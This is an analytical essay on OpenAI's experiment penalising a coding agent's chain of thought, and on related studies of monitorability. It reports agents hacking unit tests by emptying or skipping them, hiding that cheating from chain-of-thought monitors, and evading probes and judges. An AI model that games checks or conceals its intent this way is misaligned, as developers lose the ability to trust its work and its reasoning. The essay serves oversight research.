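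Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at one task. It hacks the tests in three, solves the task honestly in two, and tries honestly but fails in the other five. Passing the tests adds 1 to the reward, and a flag from the monitor subtracts 1. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's formula may differ. The table gives each attempt's score after the procedure subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation.

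| Kind of attempt | Baseline agent | Pressured agent, every hack flagged | Pressured agent, no hack flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack (3 attempts) | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Honest solution (2 attempts) | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Honest failure (5 attempts) | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

Without the penalty, training reinforces hacks as strongly as honest solutions. It also discourages honest failures, which outnumber honest solutions, so honest attempts overall become less common and hacks more common. When the monitor flags every hack, an honest solution scores twice as much as it does without the penalty, and honest attempts become more common.

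This explanation is an interpretation, and it is weaker if the pressured agent was already ahead by the point that OpenAI marks as the start of the baseline agent's cheating. The penalty can only steer an agent away from hacks it would otherwise attempt, and the baseline agent presumably cheated little before then, so there wasn't much cheating for the penalty to displace. A few hacks might still matter on hard tasks, where honest solutions are rare and a single success gets a very high score.

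Another possibility is that the penalty improved the reasoning itself. Kaufmann and colleagues point out in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* that some rewards for the reasoning text lead a model to reason more soundly and so give better answers. A monitor that looks for cheating is a crude way to get this effect, but an agent that can't write out a plan to skip the tests may be more likely to write one to fix the code.

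It is also unclear whether the pressured agent became a better programmer or just tried honestly more often, because OpenAI's curve of honest solutions would rise either way. An agent that can solve half its tasks but cheats on every second one will solve about a quarter of them honestly. If it stops cheating, that share doubles without any gain in skill.

*Steering RL Training*, which uses the same coding environment as Wong and colleagues, comes closer to separating the two. The researchers penalized a small model for hacking, using a perfect monitor that checked every answer against the genuine tests. They then tested the model on problems where the loophole was closed, so cheating could not raise its score.

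The penalized models did better than models trained without any loophole. If the penalty only stopped hacks from replacing honest work, it should have raised performance no higher than that of the loophole-free models. The result surprised the researchers, who suggested that hacking might go along with poor reasoning in general, or that the loophole-free models might also have been attempting something like hacking that was hard to detect. They had switched off the model's written reasoning, so the result concerns penalties for hacking in general and does not directly explain OpenAI's gain. Still, it makes the gain less puzzling and suggests that some of it could have been a real improvement in skill.

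### Cheating the monitor missed

The improvement did not last. Later in training, the researchers report, the pressured agent began to show obfuscated reward hacking, meaning that it kept cheating but its chain of thought no longer revealed it. The baseline agent also cheated more over time, according to Mowshowitz's description of the charts, but its reasoning usually revealed it. The monitor flagged almost none of the pressured agent's cheating, so its recall on that agent had fallen close to zero.

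*Steering RL Training* reports that training can start to reinforce hacking again even when the monitor catches most hacks. This happens whenever the average reward for hacks, after penalties, is higher than the average for all attempts.

In the example with ten attempts, honest attempts succeed two times in seven, so their average reward is about 0.29. The average reward for a hack is 1 minus the monitor's recall. Hacking therefore starts to become more common once recall drops below about 71%, even though the monitor still catches most hacks at that point. Hacks the monitor misses get the highest reward, so training makes them more common. Recall then falls further, which raises the average reward for hacking.

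This may help explain how an agent could go from mostly honest work to mostly hidden cheating while the penalty stayed the same, but it does not explain what first pushed recall down. Kaufmann and colleagues found that it is harder for a model to learn to satisfy a penalty on its reasoning when the penalty conflicts with what it must do to earn the rest of its reward. They attribute this to current models' strong tendency to reason openly. If OpenAI's agent had the same tendency, it would have needed a good deal of training to overcome it, which fits with the hidden cheating appearing late.

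Mowshowitz also notes that the charts show the share of honest solutions falling for both agents after a while, which OpenAI's caption does not mention. He attributes the decline to cheating being "optimal" for the agent, with or without the monitor.

The last column of the table shows how this could happen to the pressured agent. Once the monitor stops detecting its hacks, every attempt gets the same score it would have received for the baseline agent. Training then reinforces the hacks and discourages honest attempts that fail, so honest work becomes less common again. On Mowshowitz's reading, the early improvement depended partly on when it was measured, because more training under the same penalty eroded it.

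The decline doesn't necessarily mean that either agent became a worse programmer, since an agent that cheats on more of its attempts has fewer left in which to solve the task. But skill may suffer too. *Steering RL Training* reports that in some runs without a penalty, the model shifted late in training from answers that both solved the problem and tampered with the tests to answers that only tampered with the tests. The paper describes this as the model "un-learning" how to give a correct response.

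### Less cheating, but more of it undetected

Even late in training, the penalized agent cheated less than the baseline agent. Summaries of the result often leave this out and imply that the penalty made no difference to how much the agent cheated. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, for instance, says the penalized systems "simply learned to hide their intentions" while continuing to exploit shortcuts.

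It is harder to say how much less the agent cheated. In the paper, OpenAI's researchers write that the pressured agent "learns to hack less" but "still hacks at a fairly high rate." The announcement's summary says that penalizing bad thoughts "doesn't stop the majority of misbehavior". Taken literally, this means the penalty prevented less than half of the cheating, but a one-line summary may not be meant as a measurement.

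A lower hack rate can also be misleading if the agent has become worse at passing the tests by any means. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking on a different coding task, avoids this problem by counting only solutions that pass the visible tests. Otherwise, a model that failed every test would appear perfectly honest. This is not much of a concern for the pressured agent while it was also solving more tasks honestly, because more honest solutions and less cheating would improve either measure. Late in training, when honest solutions were declining, it would be useful to have the hack rate both for all solutions and for those that passed.

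For a developer who relies on the monitor, the number of hacks it misses may matter more than the total. Say the baseline agent cheats in 60 of 100 attempts and the monitor flags 54 of them. The pressured agent cheats in only 40, but the monitor flags just 2. Cheating has fallen by a third, while undetected cheating has gone from 6 attempts to 38. (These figures are invented too, but they fit OpenAI's description.)

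If the developer ignores the monitor and uses all the code, the pressured agent is the better choice because it produces 40 hacks instead of 60. If the developer discards every flagged attempt, the baseline agent leaves 46 attempts, of which 6 (13%) are hacks, and the pressured agent leaves 98, of which 38 (39%) are hacks. Far more of the baseline agent's work is discarded, but the rest is more trustworthy. Staff can also use its flagged hacks to find loopholes to repair, as they did with exit(0) and SkipTest, while the pressured agent's hidden hacks give them almost no such information.

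OpenAI reached the same conclusion, writing that the small gain in capabilities may not be worth the loss of an effective monitor. This seems right for a company that trains its own agents and can act on what the monitor finds. The case is weaker for someone who has no use for the monitor's flags, although they too would lose the ability to find out later how much their agent cheats.

Without its ground-truth check, OpenAI might have mistaken the later phase for a continuation of the earlier one, because the monitor flags an agent that hides its cheating as rarely as it flags an honest one.

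### How far one experiment can be trusted

A single experiment can show that this can happen, but not how often it happens or how much of the result depends on OpenAI's particular choices. The company tested one class of its own models on an artificial family of tasks, with a fixed monitor that read only the reasoning. The announcement shows one curve for each agent and does not mention repeated runs or penalties of different sizes.

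Repeated runs matter because one run may find a hidden hack that another never does. *Steering RL Training* ran each setup three times and concluded that looking at a single run "would often have led to incorrect conclusions." With a penalty based on a monitor that was right 90% of the time, only one of the three runs ended in reward hacking. Across the paper's experiments, most runs either never hacked or began hacking on 40 to 60% of attempts.

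Zhou and Tao (2026) found in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that runs differing only in random seed could end with either a little hacking or almost nothing but hacking. The gap between OpenAI's two agents could therefore be partly due to chance. The collapse in the monitor's recall is harder to attribute to chance, because the monitor missed almost all of the pressured agent's cheating while the baseline agent remained open about its own. But a second run might have reached that point much earlier, much later, or not at all.

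The size of the penalty could matter just as much. In *HACKTRACE*, which used detectors that examine the model's internal activity, a light penalty left a successful cheat with a reward of 0.56 or 0.66, depending on the detector, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08. Cheating was therefore still the best option on problems where no honest solution passed the visible tests. With a heavier penalty, the model cheated in only about 1% of attempts. A result at one penalty size is thus weak evidence of what would happen at another. A heavier penalty might still not have kept OpenAI's agent honest, because raising the penalty also increases the incentive to evade the monitor.

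The design of the monitor matters too. After their small model evaded accurate monitors on coding problems, Wong and colleagues built better monitors for two other tasks, giving medical advice in a chat and writing biographies. The rate of hacking on those tasks fell from between 70 and 100%, depending on the run, to zero. These tests did not involve a chain of thought, and the model was far weaker than OpenAI's, but the results are a reason to doubt that training against a monitor inevitably leads to hidden cheating.

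It is also hard to predict from OpenAI's experiments how long the early phase would last in other training runs. In the paper's summary, OpenAI's researchers write that direct pressure on the chain of thought can "quickly" lead to hidden cheating, and Mowshowitz calls the amount needed "remarkably small". But a developer with a different model, a different penalty and thousands of varied tasks can't predict the timing from the number of epochs on a set of simple tasks with one obvious loophole. The order of events is more likely than the timing to be the same in other runs, because hiding a hack is harder to learn than not cheating.

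## Why the reasoning stopped revealing the cheating

OpenAI published one attempt by each agent along with the reasoning behind it. The baseline agent took only a few lines to state its plan to skip every test. The pressured agent wrote several paragraphs that read like ordinary debugging. One of the tests expected a counter called "succession" to be 0 after a new build. The agent looked for the code that was raising the counter, decided that one function was responsible, and reasoned that this function should not change the counter.

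Anyone reading the agent's reasoning up to that point would expect a repair. In the last line of the reasoning, the agent planned to fix the function, "or test adapted to behavior". It then emptied the test and described this in a code comment as "adjusting expectation".

OpenAI writes that this reasoning does not make it clear that the agent will hack the tests. That seems fair, although the last few words are a hint. OpenAI chose both examples and does not say how typical they are.

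### Whether the agent was writing in code

Steganography means hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. Caleb Biddulph, commenting under Kokotajlo's post on the results, at first thought the pressured agent had probably learned to do this, hiding complex information from the monitor in its debugging notes. The notes were hard to follow and much longer than the baseline agent's, and they contained the strange phrase "Depurate differently". ChatGPT told him that "depurate" means to sanitize and has nothing to do with programming.

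He later withdrew most of this. Someone pointed out to him that the hack was simple enough for a model to carry out without any written reasoning. When he reread the notes, he found them coherent and decided they had been hard to follow mainly because he didn't know the project. He now thought the debugging was probably meant for the monitor to see, and that the agent had slipped its decision in at the end. If the agent had said more plainly that it would change the test to match the code, it would probably have triggered the monitor.

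Biddulph still found "depurate" odd. The agent may simply have mixed languages, since *depurar* is the usual Spanish word for debugging a program. He had also noticed that OpenAI's model left out words such as "the" and "is", which he saw as a possible step toward a private language. Another commenter replied that at least one model without any reasoning training does the same.

Biddulph suggested two ways to test whether the written reasoning contributed to the cheating. Researchers could repeat the training with no chain of thought, or further train the agent that had been trained against the monitor, this time without one. If the resulting agent cheated just as much, it didn't need written reasoning to cheat. OpenAI's announcement reports no such test.

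### Information that is missing or that the monitor misses

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give a mathematical form to the difference between reasoning that leaves information out and reasoning that the monitor fails to understand. They begin with an ideal monitor that knows exactly how likely each piece of reasoning is to lead to cheating. They then ask how much more accurate it is when it reads the reasoning than when it knows only the task. They call this improvement the uplift, δ, and prove that

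0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

Here X is the task, Z is the chain of thought and Y is whether the output cheats. I(Y; Z | X) is the *mutual information* between the reasoning and the cheating. It measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about whether an attempt cheats, for someone who already knows the task.

Suppose an agent cheats in 40 of 100 attempts at one task. A monitor given only the task does best by labeling every attempt honest, which is right 60% of the time. If the agent's reasoning announces every hack it carries out, and only those, the ideal monitor is right every time, and the uplift is 40 percentage points. But if the agent writes the same sort of debugging notes whether or not it is about to cheat, the mutual information between its reasoning and its cheating is zero, and so is the uplift. No monitor that reads only the reasoning can then do better than 60%, however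 capable it is.

Reasoning can be informative about the output without being any help here. If O is the output, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side is everything the reasoning reveals about the output. The right side splits this into what the reasoning reveals about whether the output cheats and what it reveals about everything else. A reader of the pressured agent's notes could guess which test the edit would concern, which belongs to the "everything else" term. The reader would still not know whether the agent would repair the code or empty the test.

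Real monitors also make mistakes that the ideal monitor would not. A monitor may wrongly predict what the agent will do after a given piece of reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues call the *information gap*. Or it may predict the action correctly but fail to classify it as cheating, which they call *elicitation error*. They show that the sum of these two errors limits how far a real monitor can fall short of the ideal one.

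If the agent reasoned in a code that only it understood, the information gap would be large. A second copy of the agent would then be a good monitor, because it would interpret the code the same way. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which are not very good at reasoning in such codes.

One transcript isn't enough to tell whether the pressured agent's remark about adapting the test was a sign of cheating. If the agent wrote such remarks mainly when it was about to cheat, GPT-4o missed a usable signal, and a stricter prompt might have recovered some of the lost recall. If the agent also wrote them before honest repairs, they were weak evidence of cheating.

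### Leaving steps out is easier than encoding them

Anwar and colleagues also set up an experiment to encourage coded reasoning. They gave small models equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044 and rewarded them for finding the right answer and for convincing a monitor, which read only the reasoning, that the answer would be wrong. A model could earn both rewards by writing each step in a private code.

A model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) instead did some of the steps without writing them down. The monitor rejected almost all of its reasoning. The model also sometimes got the unwritten steps wrong, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. A model with 7 billion parameters could evade the monitor without a similar loss of accuracy.

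The smaller model showed signs of using a code only after the researchers also rewarded it for reasoning from which its own answer could be predicted, which discouraged it from leaving steps out. In three of the five runs with this reward, the model combined omission with a weak code, for instance by writing mistakes into its reasoning and ignoring them when it answered. In a fourth run, it stopped trying to fool the monitor. In the fifth, the researchers had also told the monitor to tolerate incomplete reasoning, so omission no longer worked reliably. That model developed heavily coded reasoning, and its ability to solve the equations collapsed.

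OpenAI's agent was much more capable than these models, so their difficulty with codes is only weak evidence about what it could have learned. The stronger argument is that it didn't need a code. Replacing a line of a test with an instruction that does nothing takes less thought than solving an equation, so the agent could leave the plan out of its reasoning with almost no loss in performance.

### When the two rewards conflict

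This explains how the agent could hide its cheating, but not why training led it to. Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a general account of when this happens. They observe that current models tend to write down all the critical steps when they solve a difficult problem. In their account, a reward for the chain of thought acts only on the words, while a reward for the output acts on the work that produces the result, whatever words accompany it.

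Whether the reasoning stays informative depends on whether the same text can satisfy the first reward and describe the work that earns the second. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- The rewards are *aligned* if writing text that scores well forces the model to do work that also improves the result. An example is a reward for logically sound steps.
- They are *orthogonal* if some text both scores well and accurately describes the work. If the model earns a reward for writing in capital letters, it can still announce in capitals that it is going to hack the tests.
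- They are *in conflict* if text that scores well cannot describe the work that earns the output reward. This happens when a monitor penalizes any mention of cheating and cheating is what passes the tests.

A developer can sort a pair of rewards in this way before training. To test whether the sorting predicts the outcome, the researchers trained models on two tasks. In one, the model had to insert a backdoor, a deliberate security flaw, into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model had to follow a series of coin flips and report the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coins. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards were in conflict but stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned.

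One of the conflicting rewards in the coin task penalized length, regardless of subject. To save space, the model used abbreviations that obscured what it was reasoning about. So a developer can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor without meaning to discourage any particular thought, because the model may write its reasoning unclearly as well as leave parts out.

Kaufmann and colleagues think some earlier experiments that put pressure on the chain of thought found no concealment partly because it is hard for models to learn to satisfy conflicting rewards. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents a similar limitation as reassuring for safety.

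The DeepMind post does not discuss the two phases of OpenAI's run, so applying its framework to them is an inference. When the agent can solve a task honestly, it can describe its solution truthfully without a penalty, so the rewards conflict only on tasks where a hack is the only way to pass the tests. If most of the early progress came from solvable tasks, the penalty would have been mostly helpful at first. Later, with fewer honest gains left, more of the reward would have come from hacks that the agent had to leave out of its reasoning.

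Anwar and colleagues saw the same sequence in their experiment. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for writing short Python programs that passed two visible tests, and used a third, hidden test to check whether the programs really worked. With a penalty from a CoT monitor, the model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then it learned to get past the monitor and went back to cheating.

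The framework does not fit OpenAI's task perfectly, because Kaufmann and colleagues are mainly concerned with work that a model has to do in writing. OpenAI's agent only had to stop announcing that it would cheat, so if concealment took a long time to appear, habit is a more likely reason than difficulty.

### Whether to mix two kinds of feedback

Kokotajlo drew a simpler rule from OpenAI's result. He wrote that developers can train an agent with feedback on its reasoning ("process-based") or on its results ("outcome-based"), but should not mix the two. He expected an agent trained only on process feedback to learn to imitate its teacher, which is fairly safe but unlikely to give the best performance. An agent trained only on outcome feedback will cheat a great deal, but its developers can see this in its chain of thought. An agent trained on both has a reason to cheat and to hide the cheating.

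Commenters in the thread questioned Kokotajlo's point about process feedback. Judging work is easier than doing it, so an agent can learn to produce the steps its teacher likes best, and these may be better than any the teacher would have written. Process feedback might therefore be more competitive than Kokotajlo thought.

It might also be less safe. One reply argued that it is safe only with short-sighted ("myopic") training, in which each step earns credit for its own approval, not that of later steps. Otherwise an agent can learn to act early to secure later rewards, for example by making a harmless-looking change to a test early in a project so that its later steps look successful.

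Kaufmann and colleagues' framework implies that the rule against mixing rewards is too broad, since a reward for capital letters does no harm alongside a reward for passing tests. In some later experiments, outcome feedback did not leave cheating visible, which is a more serious problem for the claim that it does.

### Hidden cheating without a penalty

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, an October 2026 study, two researchers at Columbia University trained three openly available models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and a version of Nvidia's Nemotron) on rewards that depended only on the output. For each task, they rewarded one copy of a model for doing what the prompt asked and another copy for doing something else. The table shows how often each copy produced the unwanted behavior by the end of training.

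| Task in the prompt | What the faulty reward paid for | Hack rate with the correct reward | Hack rate with the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Judge two responses fairly | Preferring the one from Google's Gemini | 0% | 93–100% |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 11–15% | 59–67% |

Although nobody penalized the reasoning, the stronger of the study's two monitors flagged only 18% of the hacking attempts on average. The models mostly kept reasoning about the task in the prompt. Some planned carefully to stay within the word limit and then wrote three times that many words.

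Monitorability still fell for two of the three models when the researchers kept rewarding long answers but removed the word limit from the prompt, so that the prompt no longer directly contradicted the reward. It rose for the third model, which tended to list the many topics it was going to cover.

A further test showed that the monitor can miss useful information written in plain English. The researchers gave reasoning from the models trained to exceed the word limit to the original, untrained models, which then wrote only the answers. Those answers broke the limit in 85 to 93% of cases. The researchers had chosen limits that untrained models would normally exceed only about 10% of the time, so something in the reasoning was producing the long answers. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, this looks like an information gap, and it involved no code.

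The coding task is the closest to OpenAI's, but its results are harder to interpret. A program that passes some tests and fails others counts as hacking, though it may just contain an ordinary bug. This is why even models trained on the correct reward count as hacking in 11 to 15% of attempts. A monitor is unlikely to find a plan to cheat in the reasoning behind such a bug.

Anwar and colleagues found that the reasoning similarly failed to reveal cheating on two of their three main tasks. Besides the Python programs, they used difficult math problems on which any negative number counted as correct, and translations of mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, where anything that compiled earned the reward. They trained models with and without a penalty from a CoT monitor. Accuracy here is the share of all attempts, honest or not, that the monitor classified correctly.

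| Task | Hack rate, no penalty | Monitor accuracy, no penalty | Hack rate, with penalty | Monitor accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 96% | 92% | 72% | 28% |
| Mathematics | 99% | 32% | 97% | 6% |
| Lean translations | 85% | 16% | 98% | 1% |

On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor was wrong most of the time without the penalty and wrong even more often with it. The Python results look more like OpenAI's, because the monitor worked until the model was trained against it.

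But the 92% may not mean that the model was open about its cheating. It cheated so often that a monitor could have scored 96% by flagging everything. The monitor was also instructed to treat the lack of a detailed general solution as a sign of cheating. When another model rated how completely the reasoning explained the final answer, the average rating was 0.8 out of 4. The unpenalized model was probably writing very little, and the monitor counted this against it. Penalized models wrote the longest reasoning in this environment, which is another reason not to take the length of the pressured agent's notes as evidence of a code.

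### Why OpenAI's baseline agent stayed open

These results make the baseline agent's behavior more surprising than the pressured agent's in OpenAI's comparison. Without any penalty, the baseline agent cheated more and more, and its reasoning usually still revealed the cheating. The penalty was the intended difference between the two agents, so it remains the best explanation for why the pressured agent's reasoning stopped revealing the cheating. But the later studies show that this can also happen without a penalty, so it is unclear why it didn't happen to the baseline agent.

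One possible reason is the agents' instructions. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* suggests that models discuss what the prompt asks for, whether or not it is rewarded. OpenAI told its coding agents to make all the unit tests pass, which was also what earned the reward. An agent that reasoned about its instructions would therefore reason about how to get the tests to pass, and one way is to skip them. In the Columbia study, the prompt did not ask for the rewarded behavior.

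An attempted remedy in the same study supports this. The researchers had another model look at outputs and their scores and guess what was actually being rewarded. They then repeated the training, adding this description to the prompt in half of the attempts and teaching the model to reason the same way without it. The monitor caught 85% of the hacks, up from 18%, and some of the coding models wrote openly that they needed to produce a buggy solution. However, the monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained on the correct reward, mostly on the judging task.

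The way an agent discovers a hack may also matter. If it first works out in writing that it could skip the tests, and then succeeds, training reinforces both the written plan and the act. Training has no written plan to reinforce when a model gradually starts giving longer answers, or happens to output a negative number that passes as correct, without planning it in writing. Before their Python experiment, Anwar and colleagues had trained the model on examples of hacked code with all the reasoning removed, which may help explain why it wrote so little.

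Neither explanation accounts for all the results. In the mathematics experiment, the prompt hinted at the negative-number loophole, yet the model still wrote what looked like genuine solutions before exploiting it. Researchers could test whether the instructions mattered in OpenAI's setting by telling a baseline agent to implement the missing code and leave the tests alone, while still rewarding it only for passing them. If the agent kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, the original agent's openness would have depended at least partly on how OpenAI worded the task.

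## Whether training could be stopped before the agent hid its intent

In OpenAI's experiments, light pressure on the chain of thought produced a more capable agent that cheated no more than the baseline, and the hidden cheating came later. It therefore seems that a developer might apply the penalty for a while, stop before the agent starts to hide its intent, and keep the benefit.

Stopping early is routine in machine learning. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and test each one on problems not used in training. When the scores start to get worse, they go back to the best checkpoint and give up whatever the model would have learned afterward. On OpenAI's toy task that may not have been much, since Mowshowitz read the charts as showing that the share of honest solutions later fell for both agents.

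OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its announcement says that light pressure "can produce more performant and aligned models." But the company advises "extreme caution" even with light pressure, because it thinks it will be hard in practice to measure when a model begins hiding its intent.

### Why the flags look the same

If we ignore false alarms, the share of attempts that the monitor flags is the hack rate multiplied by recall. In the earlier example, the agent has a hack rate of 40% and the monitor has 90% recall, so the flag rate is 36%. Suppose more training under the penalty lowers the flag rate to 3.6%. The agent could be hacking less often, the monitor could be missing more of its hacks, or both.

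| Agent | Hack rate | Recall | Flag rate | Share of unflagged attempts that are hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 90% | 36% | 6% |
| Has mostly stopped cheating | 4% | 90% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Has mostly started hiding | 36% | 10% | 3.6% | 34% |

The monitor's output isn't enough to distinguish the last two cases. Reading the flagged attempts doesn't help, because in both cases they are all real hacks. False alarms make the worse agent look slightly better. If the monitor also flags 2% of honest attempts, its flags cover 5.5% of all attempts by the agent that reformed and 4.9% by the one that hides.

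The difference is in the attempts that nobody flagged. If people read ten of the hiding agent's unflagged attempts, chosen at random, they would find at least one hack about 98% of the time, provided they can recognize hacks. OpenAI's point that human review does not scale applies much less to reading ten attempts than to reading all of them.

But by then it is too late to stop training early. A developer who wants to stop when hiding begins has to notice hidden hacks while they are still rare. If 1% of the unflagged attempts are hacks, people would have to read about 300 unflagged attempts for a 95% chance of finding at least one hack, and repeat this at every checkpoint.

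A model can also learn evasion before it cheats much. Wong and colleagues trained their small coding model against a probe, a classifier applied to the model's internal activity instead of its text. They built the probe from hacks in three earlier runs of the same environment. In new runs with a different random order of problems, the probe kept reward hacking down, but the model learned to shift its internal activity away from what the probe could detect. Someone counting hacks in those runs would have seen little wrong. The model wrote no chain of thought, so we don't know whether written reasoning can also become evasive while hacking stays low.

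### Checks that stay out of the reward

A developer needs evidence of cheating that the agent has had no incentive to hide. The most direct evidence would come from a ground-truth check on tasks with a planted loophole, like OpenAI's. A developer could give the agent such tasks at every checkpoint without letting the results affect its reward. The evaluations that Guan and colleagues released include a set called Impossible Coding Tasks. Tasks with no honest solution suit this purpose well because any attempt that passes the tests must have cheated.

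There is some evidence that hiding learned on ordinary tasks would also show up on planted ones. In *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen tasks*, researchers trained models on three of four sets of hackable tasks, penalizing either the reasoning or the summary that followed it. The models also hid their reasoning on the set left out of training. This is worrying in general, but it makes planted tasks more useful as a warning.

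Planted tasks would miss hacks that differ from the ones they were designed to catch. An agent might stop using exit(0) and learn to write programs that search for the test file when they run. A check for exit(0) would then find nothing, even though the agent was still cheating. A capable agent might also learn to recognize planted tasks that look artificial and behave well only on those.

An action monitor kept out of the reward could cover real tasks as well, even if it caught only half of all hacks. For example, its flag rate might start at 20%, then fall to 2% if the agent mostly stopped hacking, but only to 18% if the agent just stopped writing about its hacks. If the CoT monitor's flag rate collapsed while the action monitor's barely moved, the developer would have a strong sign that the agent was hiding its intent.

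This comparison works only if the action monitor's recall holds steady while the agent changes, and it may not. In some of Wong and colleagues' runs, a language model judged the answers, and its verdict set the penalty. By the end, the judge's accuracy had dropped by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other language models that had played no part in training dropped by 30 to 34%, so the trained model had learned tricks that work on such judges in general. For instance, 29% of its hacks had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor. That penalty was for the answers themselves, whereas OpenAI's agent lost reward only for its reasoning and so had less incentive to disguise its edits.

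It might seem wasteful to have a working action monitor and not train on it. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways in which a penalty on outputs alone can spoil the reasoning. A model that learns to produce innocent-looking output may carry the habit over into its chain of thought. And because each token depends on those before it, innocent-looking reasoning makes innocent-looking output more likely, so training reinforces the two together. A developer who adds the action monitor to the reward therefore risks losing both monitors. (Even outside the reward, an action monitor will miss hacks that look like ordinary code.)

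Developers could also measure the monitor's performance directly with a separate test, such as OpenAI's monitorability evaluations. A falling score from one checkpoint to the next would suggest that the agent's reasoning had become less informative. OpenAI says it will report results from such tests for its future frontier reasoning models as long as monitorability remains an important layer of its safety strategy.

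But such a test measures openness only in the situations it covers. An agent could keep mentioning the hint in a math question while leaving test tampering out of its reasoning. The test also requires some misbehavior. Guan and colleagues do not report a score from an outcome-property evaluation with fewer than three positive cases, so an agent that has really stopped misbehaving may get no score. Using the score as a stopping rule could also end training unnecessarily. The apparent decline on the sandbagging evaluation turned out to be a statistical error, but it could have led a developer to abandon the later part of a large training run.

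### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needed

A check that does not depend on the content of an agent's reasoning would be especially useful once the agent has learned to make that reasoning sound innocent. Wang, Joshi and colleagues propose one called TRACE in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (October 2025). It is based on the observation that a model hacks when hacking is easier than doing the task. A model that has already learned a shortcut doesn't need most of the reasoning it writes, however careful that reasoning looks.

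To measure this, they cut a chain of thought short at several points, force the model to answer immediately, and record the average reward at each cut. For math they sample five answers per cut, while for code they take one and use the share of test cases it passes. They plot the reward against the percentage of the reasoning kept, and the score is the area under the curve.

In a made-up example, the text is cut at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length. An honest model might score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, for an average of 0.36. A model copying a leaked answer might score 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.94. A plain average only approximates the area under the score curve, but the example shows why the measure still detects copying when the model pads the text with plausible steps. A result counts as a hack if it is above the model's average score before reinforcement learning, when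 the model is assumed not to have been hacking yet.

Wang and colleagues tried this on small open models that they had trained on problems with deliberate loopholes. In some math problems, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. In others, the scoring program accepted any negative number. In the coding problems, either the prompt contained a solution or any program containing the word "else" earned a reward. To identify hacks, the researchers changed the hint or closed the loophole and checked whether the answer was still marked correct.

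TRACE was compared with CoT monitors much larger than the models being monitored, using the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. For one model trained on math problems with the leaked answer, TRACE came close to 1.0, while the CoT monitor leveled off at about 0.7. On code with the leaked solution, TRACE scored 0.6 and the CoT monitor scored less than 0.1. Reasoning length did not help detect hacking, because it changed in much the same way for hacking and honest models.

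TRACE also helped find a loophole that nobody had pointed out. The researchers split a model's answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them. It identified the ID numbers, but failed to do so when the researchers grouped the answers by the CoT monitor's verdicts instead.

TRACE is promising for OpenAI's problem, since emptying a test takes little thought. But a hack that needs as much reasoning as the task itself would not stand out. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to write such hacks down, where a CoT monitor can catch them, but an agent trained under CoT pressure might leave them out. One of their smallest models stopped writing any reasoning when it hacked, so there was nothing to cut. An honest model that overthinks easy problems also gets a high score. A coding agent reasons and acts in turns over a long session, so it is less obvious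 where to cut and what counts as an early answer. Nobody had penalized these models' reasoning, so the study doesn't show how well TRACE would work on an agent that had learned to hide its intent from a monitor.

The measure would probably stop working if developers put it into the reward. Wang and colleagues expected this but left it to others to test. Zhou and Tao have since trained a model with 8 billion parameters against two measures closely related to TRACE. Both track how early in its reasoning a model settles on its final answer. The model saw one test for each programming problem, and the easiest hack was to return the output that test checked for.

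In all six runs, the median score at the end was zero, which is supposed to show that the model was no longer jumping to a shortcut. But the share of answers that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one ranged from 9 to 94%. In one of the bad runs, every answer opened with the same stock sentence about carefully reading the tests, which delayed the hack until after the point where the score was measured. Only the hidden tests separated the good runs from the bad ones, so the ambiguity in the table of flag rates occurred in a real experiment.

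### Choosing a checkpoint by its test results

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott argues that keeping a check out of the reward makes a big difference, even though a developer who stops training when the check looks bad is still selecting for agents that pass it. He imagines a list of ideas for training AI, 90% of which produce a misaligned system, meaning one whose aims differ from what its developers want. A test passes 90% of the aligned systems and fails 90% of the misaligned ones, but a small adjustment is enough to get a misaligned system past it.

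If developers train against this test, MacDermott expects the misaligned systems to make the small adjustment. Only about 10% of the systems that pass would then be aligned, the same share as with no test. If developers instead finish training, run the test and discard the systems that fail, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned systems out of every 100 pass, so half of the systems that pass are aligned.

That second figure assumes that each attempt is independent. Checkpoints from a single run are not, because each is a further-trained version of the last. MacDermott acknowledges that developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and can overfit to the test, though he says this is usually a much smaller problem than overfitting in training. A commenter adds that training ideas probably succeed or fail together. If none works, the test only selects the failed attempt that is hardest to detect.

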